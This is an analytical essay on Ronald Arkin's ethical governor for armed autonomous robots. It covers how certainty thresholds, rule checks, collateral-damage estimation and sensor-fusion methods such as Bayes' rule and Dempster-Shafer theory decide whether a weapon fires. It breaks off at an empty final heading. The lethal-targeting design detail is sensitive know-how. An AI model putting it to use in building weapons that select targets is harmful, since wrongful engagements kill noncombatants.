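# Evidence and certainty thresholds in ethical governors for lethal robots

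## What an ethical governor is and what it needs to know

An ethical governor is a software component that checks each lethal action an armed robot is about to take against coded rules, most of them taken from the law of war, and suppresses the action if it breaks one. It sits between the robot's controller, the program that selects the next action, and the actuators, the hardware that carries out the action, including the weapon. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, call it a "bolt-on component" because it works on the controller's output without changing the controller.

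The name comes from the mechanical governor on James Watt's steam engine, which cut the steam supply when the engine ran too fast and so kept its speed within set bounds. Arkin and colleagues applied this idea to robots, using ethical bounds. When a proposed attack falls outside these bounds, the governor replaces it with no action or with an alternative that the rules allow. It also notifies the robot's planning software, which can look for another course of action, and reports to the human operator which rule was involved.

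Suppose the camera on an armed drone flying over a town picks up a truck parked near a hospital. The truck might be carrying soldiers. The controller issues a command to fire on the truck, and the governor has a moment to pass or block the command.

### Origin and present status

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006. According to Communications of the ACM, he received a three-year grant of $300,000, far less than any of his earlier defence grants. The first year went to a survey of opinion on lethal robots, the second to design and the third to a working prototype. In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Arkin described the result as an artificial "conscience" that keeps a robot within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Rules of engagement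 are a military authority's orders on when and how its forces may use violence in a given operation. Dennis and Fisher (2018) report in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that the field generally credits Arkin's group with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

In *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a set of slides for a defence-industry audience, Arkin (2014) said he did not expect a robot to be perfectly ethical on the battlefield, only to behave better than human soldiers do. He pointed to a 2006 US Army survey in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Navy, similarly argued that engineers do not have to build a truly ethical machine first; it seems enough to program a robot to comply with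 the laws of war and the rules of engagement. They added that this may be less straightforward than it first appears. Most of the trouble with certainty thresholds comes from the difficulty of programming that compliance.

Arkin's group built a research prototype and ran it in simulation, using MissionLab, the laboratory's own software for specifying robot missions. In one demonstration, a simulated drone comes upon a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it has permission to attack. The controller orders an attack, but the governor blocks it because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark and a coded rule forbids attacks close to one. Arkin described the work as a "proof of concept" in his 2014 slides. In his first long report on the design, he called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Schneier, 2008, *Ethics of Autonomous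 Military Robots*).

Weapons that select and engage targets without a human triggering each shot are much older than the ethical governor. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) lists the ship-defence systems Phalanx and Aegis, the Patriot air-defence missile, and loitering munitions of the Harpy class, which circle over an area until they find a target. A web search in autumn 2026 found no fielded weapon that contains an ethical governor. This is weak evidence that none exists, because armed forces do not usually publish their targeting software and Arkin could not say what became of his work. "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback," he told Communications of the ACM.

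The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, places the duty to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement on the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. A Senate committee's draft defence bill from the same month would require autonomous weapons to comply with international law and the rules of engagement, allow for human supervision, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. A governor would be one way to work towards meeting these requirements, but the draft, in Liang's summary, specifies no particular kind of software. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes Army guidance of 1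 October 2026 that seeks faster fielding, by fiscal year 2028, of autonomous fires, combat vehicles and target acquisition, a list that includes no rule-checking component.

### The rules

Discrimination means distinguishing lawful targets from people and objects that no one may attack. For example, an army may attack a truck full of enemy soldiers on their way to the front, but not a truck full of bakers.

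Proportionality, in the US Army wording that Arkin quotes, means that the loss of life and damage to property incidental to an attack "must not be excessive" in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker expects. So even if the truck does carry soldiers, a bomb whose blast would reach the hospital wards may break the law where a smaller weapon would not. Arkin's design handles this in a separate step, which searches for the combination of weapon and release position that does the least collateral damage while still destroying the target.

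Rules of engagement are narrower than the law and change from one operation to the next. A commander might forbid any attack outside a marked zone, or order the destruction of every military convoy within it.

The software reduces all of this to two kinds of rule. A prohibition forbids an attack and can come from the law of war or the rules of engagement. An obligation requires an attack and can come only from the rules of engagement or the mission orders. The governor checks both before the weapon fires. It stops the attack if any prohibition applies, and otherwise allows it only if at least one obligation covers the case. Arkin writes that "Permissibility alone is inadequate," so the governor blocks even a lawful shot at the truck if no obligation covers it.

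This is stricter than a filter for illegal acts, so the robot needs evidence that an attack is lawful and also that this truck is one of the things its orders tell it to destroy.

### Evidence, belief and permission

The truck example helps distinguish three things that are easily confused: the sensor data, the system's estimate of the situation, and what the rules permit given that estimate.

The drone's heat camera detects nine warm shapes under a canvas roof. Its ordinary camera shows green paint and some long, thin objects. The evidence consists of these readings, which don't identify anyone as a soldier.

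The belief is an estimate that the software derives from the evidence, such as a score of 0.85 for the statement "this truck carries soldiers". "Belief" is shorthand here for a value in the machine's memory. To calculate it, the software must already link warm shapes, green paint and long objects to soldiers. Either a programmer wrote that link down or a learning algorithm extracted it from thousands of labelled pictures.

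The rules permit the weapon to fire at a truck if the system treats as true that the truck is a military target, that it is in the permitted zone and covered by an order, and that no protected site is too near.

The evidence, the belief or the permission can be wrong even when the other two are sound. Dirt on the lens can corrupt the evidence. The belief may be false despite accurate evidence, because the nine warm shapes are farm workers and the long objects are hoes. Permission may also be wrong when the belief is correct, for example because a programmer set the safe distance around hospitals at 50 metres when the weapon's blast reaches 100.

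The farm workers are the worrying case because even a governor with flawless rules will approve the attack on them, and its log will show that every check passed. The rules apply only to statements about the truck, so they are only as useful as those statements are accurate.

Arkin's prototype follows the same division. Evidential reasoning turns sensor data, mission parameters and outside intelligence into assertions, which are yes-or-no statements about the situation. Constraint application then tests the rules against those assertions. Dennis and Fisher surveyed the main systems that claimed to reason about ethics and found that only the ethical governors made this two-part structure explicit. They also judged evidential reasoning particularly under-explored across the field. In the published case studies, it was either very simple or replaced by an oracle, a stand-in that gives the rule-checker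 the right information in the right form.

### The statements behind a decision to fire

The algorithm that Arkin and colleagues published shows what a governor has to classify as true or false before it can permit or forbid an attack. For the truck, the list is roughly as follows.

| Statement | What the robot has to go on | What remains to infer |
|---|---|---|
| The target is a combatant or a military object | Images, heat, movement, perhaps an intelligence report | Who the people are, or what use the truck serves |
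| The people in it have not surrendered and are not out of action through wounds | Posture, movement, direction of travel | Their physical condition and their intentions |
| The target is inside the permitted zone | An estimated position; a boundary that planners entered before the mission | Which side of the line the truck is really on |
| No protected site is too close | An estimated position; a map or list of sites | The true distance, and whether the map is complete and current |
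| An order requires an attack on this kind of target | Orders loaded before the mission | Whether the truck belongs to the class the orders name, and whether they still stand |
| The attack serves a military need, and the civilian harm would not be excessive for it | Weapon data, a priority level for the target, traces of people nearby | Who is in the hospital and the street, how far the blast will carry, what the truck's loss would cost the enemy |

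No sensor observes anything in the left-hand column. The zone comes closest, since satellite navigation gives the drone its own coordinates. But the drone has to work out the truck's position from those coordinates, the camera angle and the height of the ground, each with some error.

Combatant status is much harder to observe. It depends on whether a person belongs to an armed force, or on what they are doing and why, and a camera records only what is visible. Uniforms help identify members of an armed force where people wear them.

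The row on surrender and wounds matters more in this example than it may seem to, because soldiers who stop their truck at a hospital may well be hurt. Under Arkin's algorithm, if an identified target surrenders or is wounded, the governor changes the target's status to noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. But the robot must first recognise the surrender or the wound, and Arkin still listed that recognition among the open research questions in 2014.

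The algorithm also runs only while a human authorisation for lethal force is in effect and someone has assumed responsibility. People supply these facts, so the robot does not infer them from a scene. But the robot has only a record that someone gave the authority earlier, and if the radio link drops, it may never receive notice that the authority has been withdrawn.

The rules cannot represent this uncertainty. The prototype's rule on cultural sites, for example, combines two assertions, that the system has identified the target and that the target is close to a cultural landmark. Each must be either true or false, so a probable identification from camera data has to be converted to one or the other before the rule can be applied.

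### The two open questions

Some part of the system has to combine heat, shape, location and intelligence reports, some of them stale or conflicting, into one estimate of how likely it is that a truck carries soldiers. Arkin and colleagues explicitly assumed that accurate target discrimination, with measures of its uncertainty, was achievable despite the fog of war, though in the same sentence they called it "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expected faster computers, more kinds of sensors and networks that combine many viewpoints to eventually let robots outperform humans. Georgia Tech's *Military Robots for the 'War After Next'* (2009) reports the same position from Arkin, that the technology to tell combatants from noncombatants did not yet exist but no fundamental limitation prevented it.

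The case studies rest on that premise too. Dennis and Fisher note that the scenarios gave the governor the relevant information up front. The funeral demonstration therefore shows that the rules give the intended answer when the identification is right, but it doesn't show that a drone could tell a muster of soldiers from a crowd of mourners. Image recognition has improved a lot since 2009 and its estimates should be better today, but they are still estimates that have to be converted into a yes or no.

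Arkin's design uses a certainty threshold, the lowest score at which the governor treats a classification as established. A target that scores below it is not eligible for attack. With a low threshold, the weapon will sometimes kill people who were not lawful targets, but with a high one it will hold fire against soldiers it could lawfully have attacked.

Arkin argues that a high threshold is more practical for a robot than for a human, because a robot has no need to protect itself when it is unsure what it is looking at. In his project's survey, 66% of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier, although the typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who already liked technology. Neither the argument nor the survey establishes a specific threshold. If the scores match actual frequencies, one in ten trucks that score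 exactly 0.9 carries no soldiers, compared with one in a hundred at 0.99. However, a governor that requires 0.99 will let more trucks full of soldiers drive away.

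## How Arkin's governor turns a certainty score into permission to fire

Arkin set out the design in a 2007 technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*, and his group described a working prototype two years later. According to his final report to the Army, the 2007 report recommended that a robot's designers suppress unethical actions after the controller generates them, build ethical limits into the controller itself, let the robot adapt after an unethical action, and advise operators on who is responsible for deploying it. The governor does the suppressing. It must have the target identified first, which the design represents in a short piece of notation.

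### The score and the threshold

The robot's perception system represents everything it perceives as a pair (p, λ), where p is a perceptual class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and λ (lambda) is the certainty score the system assigns to that classification. Each class has its own certainty threshold, τ (tau).

Arkin and Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of course slides on the 2007 report, give the rule that connects the two numbers. If β is a behaviour, meaning a function from what the robot perceives to what it does, then:

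- β(p, λ) = no response, if λ < τ
- β(p, λ) = some response r, if λ ≥ τ

Suppose τ for combatants is 0.90. The robot does not respond to a truck it classifies as (combatant, 0.85). It can respond if the certainty is 0.90 or higher, and how far the certainty exceeds 0.90 does not affect whether it does.

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) keeps this notation for the prototype. The perception system is responsible for producing λ for every relevant stimulus, fast enough for real-time control. The thresholds can differ between classes and missions, and someone has to enter them before the operation starts.

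In behaviour-based robotics, the tradition Arkin's design extends, engineers build a robot's behaviour from simple links between a stimulus and a movement, and λ measured the strength of the stimulus. For a robot that steers away from walls, λ might rise as a wall gets nearer, and the robot would ignore the wall while λ was below τ. Arkin kept the formula but used λ for certainty.

This is a neat reuse, but λ has to be more precise as a certainty score than as a stimulus strength. The wall-avoiding robot only needs λ to rise as the wall gets closer, and if the engineer picks a bad scale, the robot bumps into things and she adjusts it. A certainty score should be calibrated, meaning that of all the trucks the system scores at 0.95, 95% carry soldiers. The formula doesn't require this, since any λ that reaches τ meets the threshold. Mistakes are also harder to notice than a bump against a wall,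 because a destroyed truck may leave little evidence of who was in it.

The (class, certainty) pair also holds only one class. A perception system might assign 0.85 to soldiers for each of two trucks, with the remaining 0.15 on bandits for one and on a medical team for the other. The governor receives (combatant, 0.85) for both trucks.

### From the score to a list of facts

The governor receives the controller's proposed action, the perception system's output, the stored rules, and outside intelligence sent over the Global Information Grid, the US military's data network. Arkin and colleagues describe the governor as a deliberate bottleneck, meant to force "a second opinion" before the robot uses lethal force.

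In the prototype, a program called the evidence generator collects the sensor data, information about the target, the proposed action and mission data, such as the boundaries of the permitted zone, which the prototype calls a designated kill zone. It uses these to create assertions, such as that the system has properly discriminated the target, that the target is inside a kill zone, or that the target is close to a medical facility. It posts the assertions on a "blackboard", a shared store that the rule-checking half of the governor reads.

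At this step the governor has to turn a λ of 0.93 into "yes, discriminated", but the 2009 report has surprisingly little on how it does so. The governor is meant to update the target's classification with any information available from the Global Information Grid, by methods that Arkin and colleagues describe as "yet to be determined but likely probabilistic". They refer the reader to their section on the prototype for implementation details, but that section has no scoring rule, no value for τ and no account of how the software compares λ with τ. It starts from assertions that the evidence generator has already made.

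The gap limits the governor's value as a second opinion. The governor does independently check whether an attack follows the rules, since the controller in the demonstrations attacks any enemy it has identified, without regard to cemeteries or hospitals. But both rely on the same perception system to identify targets. If that system mistakes hoes for rifles, the governor will make the same mistake, and only outside intelligence could correct it. The group had not yet chosen a method for using such intelligence.

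Each time the controller proposes an action, the evidence generator recomputes everything on the blackboard, and the rule-checker evaluates the active rules again. Earlier permission therefore doesn't carry over. If the people in the truck climb out with their hands up, the next cycle can produce a different result, provided the sensors detect the surrender.

Repeated checking also carries a risk that Arkin and colleagues do not discuss. Scores from a moving camera fluctuate, and the published algorithm does not require λ to stay above τ for any length of time, so a single high reading is enough. Suppose noise lifts a harmless truck's score over the threshold in one cycle out of a hundred, and the cycles are independent. The chance of at least one crossing in a hundred cycles is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The real figure should be lower, because successive images of the same truck resemble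 each other. Still, the chance that a wrong score crosses the threshold depends on how long the drone watches as well as on τ. Requiring several high readings in a row would reduce the chance of a wrong score being accepted.

The governor stores its rules in two databases. Long-term memory holds the law of war, which rarely changes, and short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Each rule has a type (prohibition or obligation), an origin, a human-readable description, a flag that shows whether it is active, and a logical form that a machine can evaluate. The constraint marshaller fetches the active rules and passes them to the constraint interpreter. The interpreter, which does not handle λ, is a small logic program written in Lisp that matches the assertions on the blackboard to the terms in each rule. Arkin and colleagues note that a more sophisticated reasoning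 engine could replace it.

### The order of the tests

The interpreter works through the tests in a fixed order:

1. Check whether the system has "sufficiently discriminated" the target.
2. Check the prohibitions. Every active one must be false.
3. Check the obligations. At least one active one must be true.
4. Run the proportionality search for a weapon and release position.
5. Engage.

If an attack would violate a prohibition, the robot checks whether anyone has surrendered or been wounded. If so, it calls for friendly forces to take a prisoner. If not, it holds fire, reports, replans and continues the mission. The robot therefore checks for surrender only after the target has passed the discrimination test and it has found that a prohibition applies. This check helps a surrendering soldier only if the rule set contains a prohibition that covers him and the sensors supply the assertion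 that triggers it.

The order of the tests matters because the cultural-site rule, for example, applies only to a target that the system has identified. If the system has not identified a group of people in a cemetery, that condition is false, so the whole prohibition is false and the interpreter finds no violation. The group is protected because the algorithm stops at the discrimination test, which comes first, and never reaches the rule. If an engineer removed that test as redundant because the rules already mention discrimination, uncertainty about the target would disable the prohibition. The obligation test might still prevent the attack, but only if the obligation also required an identified target.

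The published versions of the algorithm differ on what happens when a target fails the first test. Arkin's 2007 version has an explicit branch for an uncertain candidate target, in which the robot does not engage. The 2009 version has no such branch. As written, the program skips to the line "Report status" and repeats the loop without reaching the command to engage, which is inside the branch for discriminated targets. The text of the 2009 report also makes clear that a target below the threshold is "ineligible for engagement", and that the robot could try tactics that raise its certainty. In their later article, Arkin and colleagues added a branch that holds fire when no proportionate attack is available, but did not restore the one for the uncertain target.

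This detail of the pseudocode matters because of the lethality permitter, the gate between the controller and the actuators. When an attack violates a prohibition or lacks an obligation, the interpreter sends the permitter a suppression message, and the permitter turns the proposed action into a harmless one. When an attack passes every test, the governor signals to the permitter that lethal force is permissible. Arkin and colleagues describe neither message for a target that fails the discrimination test. The controller's command to fire would therefore reach the actuators if the permitter stays open until it receives a suppression message, but not if it stays shut until it receives permission.

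The first reading fits the report better, because Arkin and colleagues require the rule checks and the proportionality check to come before any lethal behaviour. But the description doesn't establish which reading is correct. The demonstrations could not have exposed a problem either, because their controller proposes attacks only on targets that the system has already discriminated. Anyone who builds a governor from these papers should restore the missing branch and make the permitter closed by default.

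### What a wrong classification does to the later steps

Once a target has satisfied the rules, a component called the collateral damage estimator picks the weapon. It starts with the most effective one and considers every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It rejects any position that breaks a prohibition, estimates the casualties and structural damage for the rest, and keeps the position with the lowest total. If that total is too high for the target's priority, the estimator moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon is acceptable, the governor blocks the attack.

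The prototype uses made-up figures for weapon effectiveness, collateral damage and military necessity. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles, a 500-pound GBU-12 bomb has a 90% chance of success and can harm noncombatants within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile has a 20% chance of success and a harm radius of 20 feet, and a chain gun has a 2% chance and a radius of one foot. Another table ranks military necessity from 1 to 5. A target at level 1 justifies no collateral damage, one at level 2 justifies a low amount, and one at level 5 justifies even a high amount.

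None of these calculations uses λ. A truck that barely reached τ gets the same weapon and the same allowance for bystander deaths as a truck that scored 0.999. If the classification is wrong and the nine people in the truck are farm workers, the estimator still counts them as combatant casualties. To keep the strike proportionate, it then searches for a release position that ensures their deaths while sparing everyone else.

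The ethical adaptor, which Arkin and colleagues describe in their later article, is the one other component that can register the error after the shot. It compares the damage the robot observes with the estimate from before the weapon's release, and it can also draw on reports from human commanders on the ground. If the damage exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin, the adaptor increases a number that the group calls guilt. As the number grows, the robot loses the use of its most destructive weapons first and eventually of all of them, until people have reviewed what happened. In the group's example, a drone bombs an enemy unit after estimating that no civilians will die, and ground forces then find two dead noncombatants.

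This safeguard is weak against mistaken identification because it works only if a person or sensor recognises the dead as noncombatants, and the original error was a failure to recognise them. The adaptor also takes weapons away without changing τ, so the robot uses a smaller weapon but judges the next truck by the same standard.

### The two simulated missions

In both test scenarios in the 2009 report, a simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flies a fixed route over an area with two kill zones. It is authorized to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside the zones. No high-priority targets are known to be in the area, so military necessity is 2 out of 5.

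The first scenario is the funeral demonstration, which the group modelled loosely on a real event. The evidence generator posts four assertions about the target, namely that it is in the kill zone, is discriminated, is close to a cultural landmark, and is a muster. The first three are enough to make the cultural-site prohibition true, which decides the case. The scenario tests whether a single prohibition can stop an attack that the orders would otherwise allow.

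In the more demanding convoy scenario, the drone has identified an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The hospital rule forbids making a hospital the object of an attack. The object here is the convoy, so no prohibition applies at first, but an obligation does: "Enemy convoys must be engaged." The estimator then searches the release positions and rejects those where the bomb would damage the hospital, because that would break the law of war, and those where it would damage the apartment building, because the convoy is not important enough to justify that. It chooses a position for a GBU-12 that leaves both buildings intact but may kill anyone in the taxi, and the governor permits the attack.

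This shows that the search can trade off weapon, position and priority and return an answer that follows from the rules, but not that the answer is a good one. A reader who thinks a minor convoy isn't worth a taxi driver's life will object to the invented table, which the group could change without changing the software.

Neither scenario tests the threshold. In the report's caption for the cemetery scene, the drone detects the muster and "confidently" discriminates it. In the second scenario, the system has identified the convoy before the governor starts, and even the taxi is "clearly identified". No run in the report includes a target whose score is just below τ or drifts across it, or a group of civilians with a high combatant score.

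The cemetery scene could not have tested the threshold, because the attack is blocked whether λ is above τ, where the prohibition applies, or below it, where the first test fails. In the convoy scene the outcome does depend on λ. The drone drops a 500-pound bomb between a hospital and an apartment block if λ is just above τ, and flies on if λ is just below. A useful experiment would have run that scene several hundred times with realistic errors in the scores, sometimes replacing the military convoy with a convoy of buses, and counted the wrongful and missed engagements at different values of τ. The software would have allowed this, but the group lacked the believable model of the perception system's errors that the experiment required.

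### Does the design assume away the hard part?

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a prominent opponent of autonomous weapons, argued in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) that the governor is a back-end system that depends entirely on information from other systems, which nobody had yet developed. It has no sensors of its own and no means of telling a combatant from a noncombatant. On this view, it is wrong to claim that the governor makes a robot respect the law of war, because most of what the law requires of a soldier in the field is the judgement that other systems must make for the governor.

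Arkin and colleagues already call this "a major assumption of this research" in the 2009 report. They answer the criticism by saying that the architecture provides a basis for acting ethically on such information "once produced". They expect someone else to build the perception system, and the governor to be able to use its output.

This is a reasonable way to divide engineering work, just as people design brakes without designing the engine. The Army project never promised a perception system. When Arkin reported to the Army that the design, implementation and testing of the architecture were complete, he was describing work on rules. The simulations support a claim about rules, but Sharkey is right that they don't support the larger claim that a robot with a governor would obey the law of war.

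The reply has a further weakness. Arkin and colleagues assume that the perception system provides both accurate discrimination and a measure of uncertainty, and a threshold depends more on the second. With τ at 0.95, a robot using a poor classifier whose calibrated scores rarely exceed 0.6 would almost never fire. It would be useless as a weapon but would do little harm. A robot using a good classifier could be more dangerous if the classifier were right about 95% of the trucks it called military but scored every one of them 0.99. All of those trucks would pass the threshold, one in twenty would be a mistake, and raising τ to 0.98 would change nothing.

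So the governor needs certainty scores that match how often its classifications are correct, even more than it needs accurate perception, but the design doesn't require such scores. The pair (p, λ) contains a class and a number, with no definition of what the number must mean. An engineer who accepted the reply and tried to build the missing perception system would learn from the 2009 report how quickly to supply λ, but not how to calculate it or check whether it was reliable.

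## Combining sensor reports about who the target is

Arkin's group left open how to combine several reports about one target. The governor could use Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives, or Dempster-Shafer theory, which also represents how far the evidence leaves a question undecided. The statistician Arthur Dempster began this theory in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in 1976. Either method can produce a λ to compare with τ, but the same reports can give a λ above τ with one method and below it with the other.

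### Bayes' rule and the base rate

Suppose a detector raises an alert for 95% of the combatants it examines and for 5% of the noncombatants. A person who triggers an alert is a combatant with probability 0.95 only if half the people the detector examines are combatants. An operator who assumes that probability without knowing the proportion of combatants may be wrong.

In a town, the share of combatants may be more like 2%. Of 1,000 people there, 20 are combatants and 980 are not. The detector flags 19 of the 20 combatants and 49 of the 980 noncombatants, so 19 of its 68 alerts are correct, or 28%. The detector is as good as before, but the base rate, the share of combatants among the people the sensor is likely to observe, has changed.

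Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an alert is if the target is a combatant than if it is not, here 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. A base rate of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and an alert raises them to 19 to 1, a probability of 0.95. A base rate of 2% means odds of 1 to 49, which an alert raises to 19 to 49, a probability of 0.28.

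Each additional alert multiplies the odds by 19 again if it is independent of the earlier ones. In the town, two alerts give odds of 361 to 49, a probability of 0.88, and three give 6,859 to 49, a probability of 0.993. The absence of an alert is 19 times more probable for a noncombatant, so it cancels one alert. A program that counts alerts but ignores the images that produced none will overestimate the probability that the person is a combatant.

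| Base rate | One alert | Two independent alerts | Three independent alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.9999 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| 2% | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.993 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.87 |

When the certainty threshold τ is 0.95, one alert is enough to meet it if half the people are combatants, but three alerts are not enough if only one person in a thousand is. In the town where 2% of people are combatants, a single alert would need a likelihood ratio of at least 931 to meet the threshold. A detector that caught 95% of combatants would then have to give false alerts for no more than about one noncombatant in a thousand.

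The base rate is the least reliable number in the calculation, because nobody has counted the combatants in the town. It also depends on which group the man is counted in. He is a resident of the town, a man on the north road and a person out after curfew, and the share of combatants may differ widely between these groups. A narrower group fits him better but leaves less data for estimating the share. If the drone points its camera only at people out after curfew, the engineer may use the higher base rate for that group, but she can't then treat the curfew violation as further evidence, because that would count it twice. The calculation doesn't answer the moral question of whether a statistic about a group can help to justify killing one of its members.

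### Reports that share a cause of error

Multiplying by 19 each time assumes that the alerts are independent once the person's true status is fixed. If he is a noncombatant, a false alert in one image must not make a false alert in the next more likely. Successive images from one camera rarely meet this condition, because a hoe that looks like a rifle in the first image will probably look like one in the second.

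Suppose that 4% of noncombatants carry something that this camera mistakes for a weapon in every image, and that the rest trigger alerts only through random noise, in about 1% of images. The overall false alarm rate is still 5%. Suppose also that 4% of combatants hide their weapons so well that the camera always misses them, and that it misses the other combatants' weapons in about 1% of images. For a single image, this detector performs exactly like the one above, and one alert in the town still gives a 0.28 probability that the person is a combatant. But a second alert raises the probability only to 0.32, and a third leaves it there. No number of alerts from this camera can raise it above 0.33, because they can't distinguish a rifle from a hoe that the camera always mistakes for one.

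A governor that wrongly treated the three alerts as independent would calculate a probability of 0.993 and pass a threshold of 0.99, even though two out of three such people would be noncombatants. A single alert from another sensor that is equally accurate but fails for unrelated reasons would add more evidence than a hundred extra images, raising the probability from 0.28 to 0.88. To raise λ without overstating the evidence, an engineer therefore needs different kinds of sensors more than additional readings.

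Intelligence reports can share a source in the same way, which is harder to notice because the copies may arrive from different offices. *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (Shafer, 2016) describes two rules on testimony that Bishop George Hooper worked out in the seventeenth century. If two independent witnesses report the same event and each is reliable with probability 0.8, the chance that neither is reliable is 0.2 × 0.2, so belief in the event is 0.96. If one witness only repeats the other, belief based on the repeated story is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Suppose two agencies report soldiers in the truck, but the second got its information from the first. The second report adds nothing to the first agency's 0.8, but a governor without that information will treat the reports as independent and compute 0.96.

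Critics of Shafer's theory said that Bayes' rule at least provides the machinery to decide whether data are independent. Shafer disagrees, and argues that both approaches need someone to judge beforehand that two pieces of evidence are separate, and "the machinery does not tell us whether to make the judgement." He is right about one-off evidence such as an informant's tip. The critics have a better case for sensors, because engineers can show two cameras the same thousand known targets, count how often both are wrong about the same target, and use the measured joint error rates in Bayes' rule instead of assuming independence. Where no such data exist, Shafer suggests sorting dependent items into groups that are independent of one another. For the truck, this could mean treating all images from one camera as a single item.

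A biased choice of reports can mislead the governor even when every report is accurate. Shafer illustrates this in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* with a well-known puzzle about three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl, one of whom will be executed. Art persuades a guard to name one prisoner who will be released, but the guard may not reveal Art's fate. When the guard names Carl, Art calculates that his chance of execution has risen from a third to a half. He would have calculated the same if the guard had named Bob, so asking the question seems to have made his position worse. Art's mistake is to consider only that Carl will be released and ignore how the guard chose whom to name. If the guard picks at random when he could name either Bob or Carl, Art's chance of execution is still a third.

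The same thing can happen on a military data network. Suppose an analyst runs the detector on ten images of a person and forwards one only if it triggers an alert. Even if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten images of a noncombatant triggers an alert is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. For a combatant it is practically 100%. The forwarded image therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 instead of 19, and in the town it raises the probability to only 0.05. A governor that receives only this image and treats it as randomly chosen will calculate 0.28. To calculate the probability correctly, it needs information about the other nine images, or at least about how the analyst selects which images to forward.

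### Leaving room for "don't know"

Bayes' rule gives a single probability, and a value of 0.5 can come from good evidence or from none. A drone may have a clear view of a truck and reliable statistics showing that half the trucks of that type carry soldiers. Or its lens may be covered in dust, and its software assigns 0.5 because there are two possibilities. Dempster-Shafer theory represents these two cases differently.

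It does this by distributing a total weight of 1 over sets of possibilities as well as single ones. For the people in the truck, the software might put 0.70 on "combatant", 0.05 on "noncombatant" and 0.25 on "combatant or noncombatant", meaning that this last share is undecided. Denœux, in *Theory of belief functions*, interprets the weight on the full set of possibilities as the probability of knowing nothing. With the dusty lens, the software would put all the weight on that set.

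Shafer's model case is a witness who is only sometimes reliable. When he is reliable, his report is true; when he is not, it is no evidence either way, since he may still be right by luck. If a witness with a reliability of 0.7 reports seeing soldiers, his report therefore contributes 0.7 to "combatant" and nothing to "noncombatant", and the remaining 0.3 stays undecided.

The theory uses the weights to calculate belief and plausibility. Belief is the weight that definitely supports a statement, and plausibility is all the weight that does not contradict it. For "combatant", belief is 0.70 and plausibility is 0.70 + 0.25 = 0.95. Denœux (2026), in *Uncertainty modelling in AI and engineering*, draws a similar distinction between what the evidence sufficiently supports and what is merely compatible with it. To get a single probability, some systems split the undecided weight of 0.25 evenly,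 which gives 0.70 + 0.125 = 0.825.

Arkin's notation allows only one λ, so someone has to choose which of these numbers to use. If τ is 0.8, the same evidence makes the weapon hold fire when λ is the belief of 0.70, but lets it fire when λ is the plausibility of 0.95 or the evenly split value of 0.825.

Plausibility is the wrong choice because when the lens is covered and the whole weight is undecided, the plausibility of "combatant" is 1, which passes any threshold. The even split gives 0.5 in that case, so the weapon would not fire on complete ignorance. In the truck example, however, missing evidence raises the even-split score from 0.70 to above 0.8. The even split also implicitly assumes a base rate of 50%. If the engineer divided the undecided quarter according to the town's base rate of 2%, the score would be 0.705 and the weapon would not fire. Belief is the cautious choice, since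 only evidence that points to a combatant can raise it.

The designer still has to account for the base rate even when the belief is high. Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to belief functions*, notes that the theory can reproduce any reasoning done with probabilities alone, so the town's base rate can enter as a separate piece of evidence, with 0.02 on "combatant" and 0.98 on "noncombatant". Combining this with the truck's weights by the theory's standard rule reduces the belief from 0.70 to about 0.06. Whoever sets τ for a Dempster-Shafer governor therefore needs to know whether λ already includes the base rate.

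A belief of 0.70 is also harder to interpret than a probability of 0.70. For Shafer, it means that the evidence is as strong as the word of a witness who is reliable 70% of the time. An armed force might want to read it as a guarantee that at least 70% of such targets are combatants, but that would treat beliefs as lower bounds on a probability, which Shafer explicitly regards as a different theory from his own. He used his method to work out which of two rooms in his Kansas house was built first, weighing hints from the ceiling, the crawl space and the neighbours. The method suited that question because nobody had statistics on such houses and little depended on a mistake. A governor's threshold is supposed to limit wrongful engagements, so somebody has to know how often targets with a given score turn out to be noncombatants.

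### Zadeh's counterexample

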